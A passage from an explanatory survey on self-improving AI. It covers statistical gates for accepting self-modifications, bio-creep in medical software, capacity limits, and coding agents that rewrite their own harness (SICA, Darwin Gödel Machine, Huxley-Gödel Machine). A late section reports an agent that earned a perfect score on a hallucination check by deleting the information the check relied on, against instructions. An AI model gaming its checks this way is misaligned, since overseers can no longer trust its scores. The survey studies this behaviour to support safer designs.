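The system also needs a test that stays valid if it checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. Wu and colleagues use a betting method, as does Shawn. Let Xᵢ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the ith fresh task. For answers that are right or wrong, Xᵢ is 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on the candidate each time. After n tasks, the gambler has

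Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

The system accepts the candidate if Eₙ ever reaches 1/αₖ. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 unit at any stopping time. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/αₖ. If the probability of reaching it were above αₖ, the gambler's expected wealth would be more than αₖ × 1/αₖ = 1 unit. The probability of ever reaching 1/αₖ is therefore at most αₖ, a result called Ville's inequality.

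With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. On the first attempt, the target is 1/0.025 = 40 units, which takes 10 wins in a row, ignoring ties. On the tenth, the target is 2,200 units, which takes 19 wins in a row.

The choice of λ affects how often real improvements pass. If every task is a win or a loss and λ is 0.2, the money tends to shrink unless the candidate's gain is above about 0.1007, so the test often misses smaller improvements. The gambler can hedge by dividing the initial unit among several values of λ and adding up the results. But the system must fix the division in advance, because choosing the most profitable λ afterwards would invalidate the test.

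### How much data a small gain needs

Wu and colleagues also give a simpler test, in which the system fixes the number of paired observations, n, in advance and checks the result once. It accepts the candidate if the average difference, X̄, is greater than √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). To find a sufficient n for a true gain of μ, we also allow for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − β, X̄ is no lower than μ − √(2 ln(1/β)/n). The candidate therefore passes with at least that probability if μ exceeds the sum of the two square roots, which gives

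n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose the shop wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.02, or two more correct answers per 100 questions. Then 2/μ² is 5,000, and √ln(1/β) is √ln 10 = 1.517. With the budget of 0.05 described above, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Error level αₖ | √ln(1/αₖ) | Paired observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.921 | 59,102 |
| 10 | 0.000455 | 2.774 | 92,091 |
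| 100 | 0.00000495 | 3.495 | 125,629 |

The error level falls about 5,000-fold between the first attempt and the hundredth, but the number of observations required only slightly more than doubles. The size of the gain matters much more, because halving it quadruples that number. Detecting a gain of 0.10 would take only about 2,400 observations on the first attempt.

These sample sizes are enough for this test, but other tests may need fewer observations. The formula allows for the two versions disagreeing on almost every question. If they disagree on only 10 per cent, a standard approximation for paired tests gives about 2,600 observations for the first attempt and 5,300 for the tenth, which is still far more than the shop's 100 test questions.

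### What SGM gives up

SGM compares only the current scores of the candidate and the incumbent, whereas a target theorem also accounts for later rewrites. In the earlier example, SGM would install the solver that brought in 140 units, although waiting would have brought in 360. It therefore has no counterpart to the global optimality theorem, and it doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

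SGM also cannot be allowed to rewrite its evaluator, confirmation data, test or budget record, whereas a Gödel machine may replace its own proof searcher. If the designers change the scoring rule, old certificates do not carry over. In return, SGM doesn't need axioms that describe the world. It does assume that the confirmation tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and that assumption can also fail.

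### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues' main simulation uses a numerical problem small enough that they can know every true gain. A program estimates 36 integrals by dividing each into between 8 and 64 intervals, and its utility is the share of answers within a set tolerance. Each run starts with 16 intervals and lasts 40 rounds. In each round, a random proposal raises or lowers the number of intervals. Proposals that pass a quick screening on eight paired tasks go on to confirmation. The table gives results for 2,000 runs at each tolerance.

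| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
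| 0.0001 | SGM | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, every screening-only run with a false acceptance included a change that did actual harm. SGM avoided this and ended 1.84 points higher, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. At the stricter tolerance, the extra evaluations brought no benefit. The lifetime budget had no advantage over separate tests at either tolerance.

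In a second simulation, with artificial gains and noisier evidence, the budget did reduce false acceptances. SGM made one in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent for separate tests. But almost all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect, and it ended with lower utility than separate tests in all four settings. When the larger gains were worth 0.10, for example, SGM accepted 0.32 real improvements per run, while separate tests accepted 1.30. By the tenth attempt, its test had only a 4.6 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size with up to 512 observations. No valid test at the same error level could have had more than a 14.6 per cent chance.

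The difficulty gets worse if the system runs indefinitely. Wu and colleagues prove that if the error levels have a finite sum and the strength of evidence from each attempt is limited, the system will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually. Their bound on the number of accepted changes is too large to predict when this will happen. Collecting more evidence on later attempts can avoid this result, but it takes increasing resources.

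Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a real learning system, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100 (photographs in 100 categories). In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates and chose the copy that performed best on development images. They then compared that copy with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images.

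| Attempt | Gain on development images | Gain on confirmation draws | Only candidate right | Only incumbent right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.69 points | +11.95 points | 3,941 | 954 | Accept |
| 2 | +0.43 points | −0.02 points | 401 | 405 | Reject |

On 12,804 further images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.36 to 77.35 per cent, and the rejected candidate scored 77.39 per cent. The run shows that the procedure can accept one change and continue from it. But the first gain was obvious, and a separate 5 per cent test would have led to the same two decisions. The revised paper also no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements. In experiments on another image collection and a simulated lunar lander, the old graphics marked changes as accepted although the lower bounds shown were below zero.

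### Medical software and gradual decline

Regulators of medical software faced the same problem earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration had traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their algorithms under a procedure agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; journal version 2021) treats such a procedure as an unending series of hypothesis tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge it as a main predecessor of SGM.

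Feng and colleagues were concerned about *bio-creep*, a gradual decline through a series of individually acceptable updates. They define an update as acceptable if it improves at least one measure of accuracy and worsens none by more than a set margin. Suppose a program detects 87 per cent of blocked blood vessels and correctly clears 89 per cent of healthy patients, and that the margin is 1 point. One update raises the first figure by 0.1 points and lowers the second by 1 point, and the next does the reverse. Both are acceptable, but together they lower each figure by 0.9 points. After 20 such updates, the program detects 78 per cent of blockages and clears 80 per cent of healthy patients. Every test result was correct, so better statistics alone wouldn't prevent this decline.

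Comparing every update with the original program would keep the program from falling far below its starting point, but would allow it to lose later improvements. Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that also compare candidates with earlier approved versions. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits ratios that involve them. In simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies, while the new policies controlled it and still approved most of the beneficial updates they could detect. SGM avoids this form of bio-creep by requiring a strict improvement in a single utility.

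Both approaches depend on the population staying the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error control holds only if the data are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A hospital that buys new scanners or starts treating older patients would break that assumption.

### Gates for language-model agents

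A self-modifying agent can also change its own task distribution. If the shop's assistant gets better at finding archived orders, customers may ask about them more often. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to correct for this in SEA, an architecture that builds on SGM. SEA keeps the language model frozen and lets the agent modify its harness and a small component that chooses among written strategies. To judge a change to the harness, it runs both versions on the same tasks and installs the change if

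L − εW ≥ −t

Here L is a lower bound on the gain in reward, W is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, ε is an assumed sensitivity to such shifts, and t is a tolerance. The correction is reliable only if ε is known accurately. Any tolerance above zero also lets slightly worse versions through, so bio-creep becomes possible again.

Sengupta takes each statistical component from published work but does not prove that the combination is safe. The experiments don't show that it is safe either. Sengupta left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long. In single runs on 52 software-repair tasks, SEA's other mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another.

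Cai and colleagues designed a "Two-Gate" rule to guard against the hidden losses described earlier, as part of a framework first called Safe Harness. The first gate requires a minimum contribution from previously failed tasks, and the second limits the average change, in either direction, on the other tasks. The rule then treats the largest change the second gate allows as a loss and still requires a net gain.

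For example, suppose the shop's assistant fails on 40 per cent of questions. A candidate's gains on those questions add 0.10 to the overall success rate, and its average change on the other 60 per cent is at most 0.10. In the worst case, it loses 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 there, so the overall gain is at least 0.04. The actual rule also subtracts allowances for error in each estimate. If every step meets the rule's assumptions and the error probabilities across all steps have a fixed total, the guaranteed gains add up over the run.

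This rule limits how far the assistant can improve. As it improves, fewer failures remain to be fixed, while the possible loss on the other questions grows. With a permitted change of 0.10, the rule can no longer approve anything once the success rate reaches about 91 per cent, even with perfect estimates. Cai and colleagues instead propose measuring each candidate's actual losses rather than assuming the maximum. This can approve further improvements, but each still requires more evaluations than the last. In their worst case, halving the remaining distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number required.

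In practice, a gate can stall progress much earlier. Cai and colleagues had a language model make 288 attempts to improve a harness for data-science problems. Depending on how the model produced the attempts, 26 to 39 per cent of them met the target for gains and losses on separate audit tasks. The validation rule, which used 48 tasks per setting, approved only two. It rejected one edit with an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks because the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 and the rule required 5. Later runs of that edit on the audit tasks supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points.

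One response is to collect evidence more efficiently. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes BranchCert, which judges a whole batch of candidates together. It runs all of them through the tasks in the same random order, so the incumbent's score on each task can be used in every comparison, and it stops when it has found a good enough candidate or ruled them all out. It can also use scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones, and then test only for differences from those predictions. Poor predictions increase the amount of testing needed but not the error rate.

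The team tested BranchCert on six recorded runs in which a model with 9 billion parameters rewrote its own prompt. BranchCert read 19.4 per cent of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. A version that assumed the worst about every unread score needed 39.9 per cent. With the same evaluation budget, a run using BranchCert completed three times as many rounds as one that scored everything. However, the guarantee covers only the fixed list of tasks, not new ones.

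### Why the set of reachable models needs a limit

An agent that edits its own learning machinery can enlarge the set of models it chooses from. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine how this affects learning. They measure the capacity of a set of models by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the models can label yes or no in every possible combination.

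Suppose an agent uses models that answer yes wherever a polynomial is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so these models can label two points on a line in all four ways but can't label three points yes, no, yes, which means their VC dimension is 2. Each extra degree adds 1, so an agent that keeps raising the degree will eventually be able to fit any labels on its 100 training examples. A perfect score on those examples would then give it no evidence about how well it will do on new ones.

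Wang, Dorchen and Jin's main theorem concerns *distribution-free learning*. This means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever the distribution of the data. Let G contain every model in every set that the agent could reach through the edits its policy accepts. For yes-or-no predictions, with independent examples from a fixed distribution, the theorem states that

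G is distribution-free learnable if and only if VC(G) is finite.

If VC(G) is at most K, a standard result says that, with n examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true errors of every model in G differ by at most a constant times √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). More data therefore makes the measured error more reliable for every model, including the one the agent chooses.

If VC(G) is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every distribution. For 100 training examples, there are 200 inputs that the models can label in every possible way. If coin tosses determine the true labels, the learner sees at most half of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest, so it gets at least a quarter of all 200 wrong on average. The same construction works for any number of examples.

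The first version of the paper required only that the VC dimensions of the individual sets have a common limit, which is too weak. Suppose each reachable set contains a single lookup table. Each set has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that chooses among all possible tables after seeing the data can memorise anything. The later version corrects this by limiting the capacity of all the sets combined.

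Requiring proof before each edit doesn't automatically prevent runaway growth in capacity. The agents in the paper make an edit only if they can prove that it immediately increases their utility. If the utility function rewards both fit to existing data and extra capacity, and a suitable edit is always available, the agent keeps adding capacity until the guarantee no longer holds. Each proof is correct, but the utility function doesn't measure performance on new data.

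To prevent this, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose an acceptance rule that is also called Two-Gate but differs from Cai and colleagues' rule. A candidate has to meet two conditions:

- Its measured error on separate validation data is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the improvement required.
- All the models in its new set belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

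Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the measured error has to fall by at least 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the incumbent's true error is at least 0.28 and the candidate's is at most 0.27, so the candidate is better by at least 0.01. If the agent starts with a true error of 0.30 and no model in the family can get below 0.10, it can make at most 20 such edits.

Unlike SGM, this rule can use the same validation data for any number of edits, because the bound already covers every model in the family. The designers must choose the family and the thresholds before they see the data. A larger family requires a larger ε, so the rule either needs more data or misses more improvements.

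The paper's first version reports numerical experiments that compare this rule with policies without a capacity limit. With Two-Gate, the learner accepted a few early edits and then stopped, and its error on test data was lower. The unrestricted learners kept modifying their sets of models, and their results on new data got worse. The later version omits the experiments.

The theorem means that an agent with unlimited capacity has no guarantee that holds for every distribution. It doesn't predict that every high-capacity model will fail, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that large neural networks often perform well on new data despite having far more capacity than such bounds would justify. A useful upper limit on capacity is also hard to calculate for an agent that can add tools, memory and planning steps, especially when it changes several components at once. If the agent can edit the rule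 that enforces the limit, each edit must also preserve the limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or adding another gate to check changes to the rule, but they don't claim to have solved the regress that the last option creates.

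## How do language-model agents that rewrite their own code compare with the Gödel machine?

The best-known self-modifying agents of recent years are *coding agents*, language models whose harness (the code around the model) lets them read, write and run software. They use neither proofs nor the statistical tests described above. Because the harness is itself software, an agent can edit it too. In all the systems below, only the harness changes, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

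### Benchmarks in place of proofs

These systems share a basic loop:

1. The system picks an existing version of the agent and collects records of tasks it attempted.
2. A language model proposes a change to the agent's code, and the agent makes the change in a copy of itself.
3. The new version attempts tasks from a benchmark, and automatic tests mark its answers.
4. A rule uses the scores to decide which versions to keep and which one to edit next.

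The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks taken from reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Another benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 shorter exercises in six programming languages.

Each part of the loop takes the place of something in Schmidhuber's design, and each replacement gives up a guarantee.

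| Part of the loop | What it replaces in a Gödel machine | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| A language model proposes an edit | The systematic search through proof techniques | If a technique can prove a target theorem, the search finds it within a constant multiple of that technique's own running time |
| The new version attempts benchmark tasks | The axioms and the proof | If the axioms are true, the rewrite really does raise utility |
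| The benchmark score measures success | Expected reward over the rest of the machine's life | The comparison covers all later rewrites |
| A rule keeps or drops the new version | The check() instruction and switchbit | Switching now is better than waiting for an alternative |
| The loop itself stays fixed | Software that can rewrite any part of itself | The system can also improve its search and its acceptance rule |

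Unlike a Gödel machine, a language-model agent that rewrites its own code needs no axioms about the world. Its mistakes can also be undone, because its designers can store every version and reset the benchmark after each attempt. A bad edit then wastes only the resources spent making and testing it, whereas a Gödel machine that has deleted its old software may be unable to restore it.

### Early systems

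Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that uses a language model L to improve other programs. They then applied the improver to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û scores an improver by how much it improves programs for other tasks. The tasks were small algorithmic problems. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let an agent replace parts of its own logic while running, and tested it mainly on mathematics and language questions. They suggest that an agent may eventually become too complex to understand itself, and so lose the ability to improve.

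*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent, SICA. In each round, the version with the best overall score so far edits its own code. Benchmark results make up half of that score, cost a quarter and speed a quarter. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Most of the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2), and one component used the reasoning model o3-mini. The last four versions scored 44, 27, 53 and 51 per cent. The drop to 27 did no lasting harm because the next edit started from the best version.

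The same method brought little improvement on difficult mathematics and science questions. On its own, o3-mini scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two question sets, while the whole system initially averaged 76 per cent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that steps added to encourage reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

SICA always builds on its best version, so it can get stuck if every small edit to that version makes it worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by keeping an archive of versions. Their system (DGM) archives every new version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Any version in the archive can become a parent unless its score is perfect.

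The chance of selection depends on a version's score, α, and on n, the number of working children it already has. Each version gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours versions that the system has explored less. Suppose the archive contains three versions:

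| Version | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| Y | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| Z | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

SICA's rule would choose X if cost and speed were equal, while the DGM usually chooses Y.

The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to view or overwrite whole files. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the success rate on a subset of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The improved agent could view selected lines, replace individual passages, and make several attempts before choosing one. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that rejected every lower-scoring version would have ended its line of descent.

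The team also ran the system without some of its parts. The Polyglot figures in this table come from 50 tasks.

| Design | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edit the best-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full design did best on both benchmarks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so the SWE-bench evidence comes from very few runs. On Polyglot, where o3-mini attempted the tasks, three full runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that luck alone doesn't explain the larger gaps on that benchmark.

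Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The evidence from Polyglot is much weaker. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent evolved there with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, it solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the original agent with each model.

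The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM still relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper co-written by Schmidhuber, argue that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They borrow the biological term *clade* for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) is the expected quality of the agent that the system would eventually choose from that clade:

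CMP(T, a) = E[U(best agent in the clade of a when the budget runs out)]

T is the current family tree, a is an agent in it, and U is the average success rate on the tasks. "Best" means the agent that the system's final selection rule would pick. The expectation depends on how the system conducts the rest of its search.

The following tree shows how CMP can disagree with the scores. Each agent has attempted 20 tasks.

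```
Start: 8 solved
├── A: 12 solved
│   ├── A1: 6 solved
│   └── A2: 6 solved
└── B: 9 solved
    ├── B1: 11 solved
    └── B2: 11 solved
```

A has the best score, 60 per cent, but both of its children score much lower. B scored 45 per cent, and both of its children score higher than B. Suppose these scores are accurate, none of A's later descendants would beat A, and B's descendants would eventually reach 70 per cent. If the system picks the best agent at the end, the CMP is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. A system that always edits the highest scorer would keep returning to A and never find the agent that scores 70 per cent.

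This is the mistake that the Gödel machine avoids when it rejects a quick gain because waiting would lead to a better rewrite. Wang and colleagues make the connection precise with a theorem: under certain assumptions, a system that could look up the true CMP of any agent could implement a Gödel machine. The assumptions are:

- Only the quality of the final agent matters, and the system earns no reward along the way.
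- Quality means performance on repeatable tasks, so an agent's expected result doesn't depend on when it attempts a task or what happened before.
- Finding proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.
- The machine's axioms are complete and tell it the utility function.

In this setting, the Gödel machine chooses between a parent and one child at a time. If it accepts the child, the child becomes the next parent; otherwise, the old parent produces another child. At the end, the machine must return either the current parent or its latest child. It can't return to an abandoned agent, so the final agent must come from the clade of the agent it chooses now. The expected quality of that final agent is the chosen agent's CMP. The optimal decision, which the Gödel machine would prove, is therefore to choose the agent with the higher CMP and keep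 the parent if there is a tie.

The assumptions remove most of what makes a real Gödel machine difficult, including the computation needed for proof search and the useful rewrites that it can't prove useful. The true CMP also already gives the answer that the proof would establish. The theorem therefore shows that CMP is a good quantity to estimate, but it gives no guarantee for a system that has only an estimate.

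### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine samples

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates an agent's CMP by pooling the results of its whole clade. If the clade has s successes and f failures, the estimate is s/(s + f). To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

and edits the agent with the highest number. A Beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1. This one has a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) and gets narrower as the results accumulate. An agent with few results can therefore draw a high number by luck, which gives the system a chance to learn more about it. This method is called Thompson sampling. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the draws vary less towards the end of the search.

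For the tree above, the calculation gives:

| Agent | Own score | Clade's successes | Clade score | Mean draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 63 of 140 | 45.0% | 45.1% |
| A | 60% | 24 of 60 | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| A1, A2 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30.0% | 31.8% |
| B | 45% | 31 of 60 | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| B1, B2 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55.0% | 54.5% |

HGM would usually edit B or one of its children. The DGM would also choose from that branch about 71 per cent of the time, mainly because B1 and B2 score fairly well and have no children yet. HGM underestimates A's CMP, since A alone already scores 60 per cent. This happens because the estimate is an average, while CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. HGM reduces this error by giving more tasks to agents that score well, which increases their share of the average.

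HGM also separates editing from testing. The DGM and SICA test each new version on a batch of tasks as soon as they create it. HGM instead decides at each step whether to create a new agent or give one existing agent one more task. To choose which agent to test, it uses the same kind of random draw but counts only the agent's own results, so an agent that fails its first few tasks doesn't get many more. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of task attempts so far, which allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and 55 after 800. The final choice also depends on each agent's own results, so the system could still return A if nothing better appeared.

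To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the best score among each agent's descendants. They calculated the estimate without the branch containing that best score, so that it didn't draw on the result it was meant to predict. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, whose estimates are the agents' own scores. These figures give more weight to estimates based on more results. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so HGM's advantage on that subset was much smaller. On Polyglot, its advantage was large with or without the weighting.

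HGM, the DGM and SICA all started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 tasks. GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, with a limit of 800 attempts. HGM reached 56.7 per cent, the DGM 53.3 and SICA 50, although SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. HGM used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the DGM. It solved only two more tasks than the DGM, so its saving in time is clearer than its lead in accuracy.

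### Learning from more than one failure

HGM improves the choice of parent, but it still bases each edit on a single failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit that use more of the archive. One compares the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, and the other compares attempts at the same task by agents from different branches. In the second kind, the agent tries to work out what the other agent did better and adapt it, rather than copy the other agent's code.

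Suppose each task depends on five parts of the agent, and one faulty part causes a task to fail. A random guess among the five has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the fault. If the same fault causes a second task to fail, and the two tasks share only two parts, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model that assumes the comparison is sound. A language model comparing two real records may still infer a pattern that isn't there.

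With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 task attempts, MGM rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on the same 60-task subset, while HGM reached 73.3 per cent from the same start. On a Polyglot subset, MGM rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent and HGM reached 77.9. Without comparisons between branches, MGM reached only 74.6 per cent on that subset, which is below HGM even though HGM has neither of MGM's two new kinds of edit. Either the two kinds work much better together or results vary a lot from run to run. The paper reports few independent runs, so it is hard to tell which.

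The designers also tested the agents evolved on Polyglot with two other sets of programming tasks. MGM's agent scored 10 points higher than the starting agent on one set and 13.3 points higher on the other, while HGM's scored 3.4 points lower on the first and 1.6 points higher on the second. MGM's edits therefore seem to have been useful beyond the tasks used to select them.

### Why the scores do not rank the methods

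The best scores in the main experiments range from 50 to 78.3 per cent:

| System | Language models | Tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) and o3-mini | 50 chosen at random | 17% | 53% |
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o1 to diagnose failures | Up to 200, in stages | 20% | 50% |
| HGM | GPT-5 for edits, GPT-5 mini for tasks | 60 | 40% | 56.7% |
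| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The same 60 | 68.3% | 78.3% |

Much of the difference comes from the language models. MGM's starting agent solved more tasks than HGM's best one. HGM scored 16.6 points higher in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in the original one, even though it had a quarter as many task attempts. With the same model, HGM and MGM differed by only 5 points, or three tasks.

With only 60 tasks and a success rate near 57 per cent, the standard error is about 6 points, which is larger than HGM's lead over the DGM. The systems also choose their best agents using the same benchmark on which they report results, so the table is more likely to include lucky scores. Access to information also differed, because the model that diagnosed failures in the DGM's SWE-bench runs could see the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that agents had memorised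 the answers.

Tests on new tasks are more informative. Wang and colleagues ran a longer search with GPT-5 mini on all of SWE-bench Verified, then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used. The starting agent solved 34.8 per cent of these tasks, and the resulting agent solved 40.1 per cent. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6 per cent with the same model, or about one task fewer than the resulting agent.

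SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value as a benchmark in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using it for the most capable models. The tasks are public, and models had learned some of the problems and solutions in training. The best reported score had also risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6 per cent of the 500 tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

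Passing the tests doesn't guarantee useful code either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that passed.

These problems affect comparisons within a single run less than comparisons between systems. If parent and child use the same language model, any solutions it memorised in training are available to both, so memorisation alone doesn't explain why the child scores higher. But a search that rewards passing flawed tests can still favour edits that help pass those tests without helping on other software.

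### Scoring an edit before running it

A Gödel machine decides whether a rewrite is worthwhile by reasoning about the code, whereas HGM has no evidence about a new edit until the edited agent has attempted a task. A new agent has no successes or failures, so its draw comes from Beta(τ, τ), which has a mean of 1/2 whatever the edit contains. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026), Darzi, Balija and He tried to predict an edit's value from its text.

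They first made 96 trial edits and measured how well the resulting agents performed on 16 tasks. They used these results to fit a linear formula that predicts an edit's score from the parent agent's success rate and eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. At each of the next 24 steps, the system proposed eight edits, ran only the one with the highest predicted score, and kept the four best agents as possible parents.

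Every method had the same number of task attempts, and each experiment was repeated 12 times. The table shows average success rates on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ consists of short Python problems.

| Way of choosing edits | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 81.2% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 57.4% |
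| Parent's success rate only | 84.2% | 85.3% | 23.0% | 60.4% |
| HGM's rule for choosing parents | 85.1% | 86.5% | 25.7% | 64.0% |
| Parent's success rate and text of the edit | 87.0% | 86.6% | 28.4% | 65.2% |

The text-based formula had the highest average in every column, but its lead over HGM's rule was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, that lead was 1.9 points (95 per cent interval −0.9 to 4.7), so it could be due to chance. Its lead over a rule using only the parent's success rate was 2.8 points (0.7 to 5.0). The predictions were weak, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34 between predicted and measured success. The trial edits also used about two thirds of all task attempts, leaving far fewer for the search. The experiment tested how HGM chooses parents, but not its method of testing agents one task at a time.

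### When the agent defeats the check

Language models sometimes write as if they had used a tool when they haven't, and Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to produce agents that didn't do this. An automatic check gave each agent a score of up to 2. One agent reduced the problem by legitimate means and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 without fixing the problem, by removing information that the check needed to detect the false claims, despite an instruction to leave it in place.

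Selecting agents by score alone would favor the second agent. More testing wouldn't correct this, because the agent would keep getting high scores for the same reason. As with the delusion box, a proof wouldn't help either if the utility function were the score itself. Zhang and colleagues hid the check's code from the agents, which made such cases less frequent, but the agents could still change the information the check read. The score was therefore evidence of improvement only for agents that had left that information intact.

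## How is a language model inside a modifiable control layer analysed?

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent edit nearly all of its own code. Other designs from 2026 divide a system into layers and specify what each layer may change. The bottom layer is a language model whose weights stay fixed or change slowly. A harness surrounds the model, and a meta level collects records of failed tasks and edits the harness. The same model often works at both levels, first attempting a task and later reading a summary of its failures and proposing a fix.

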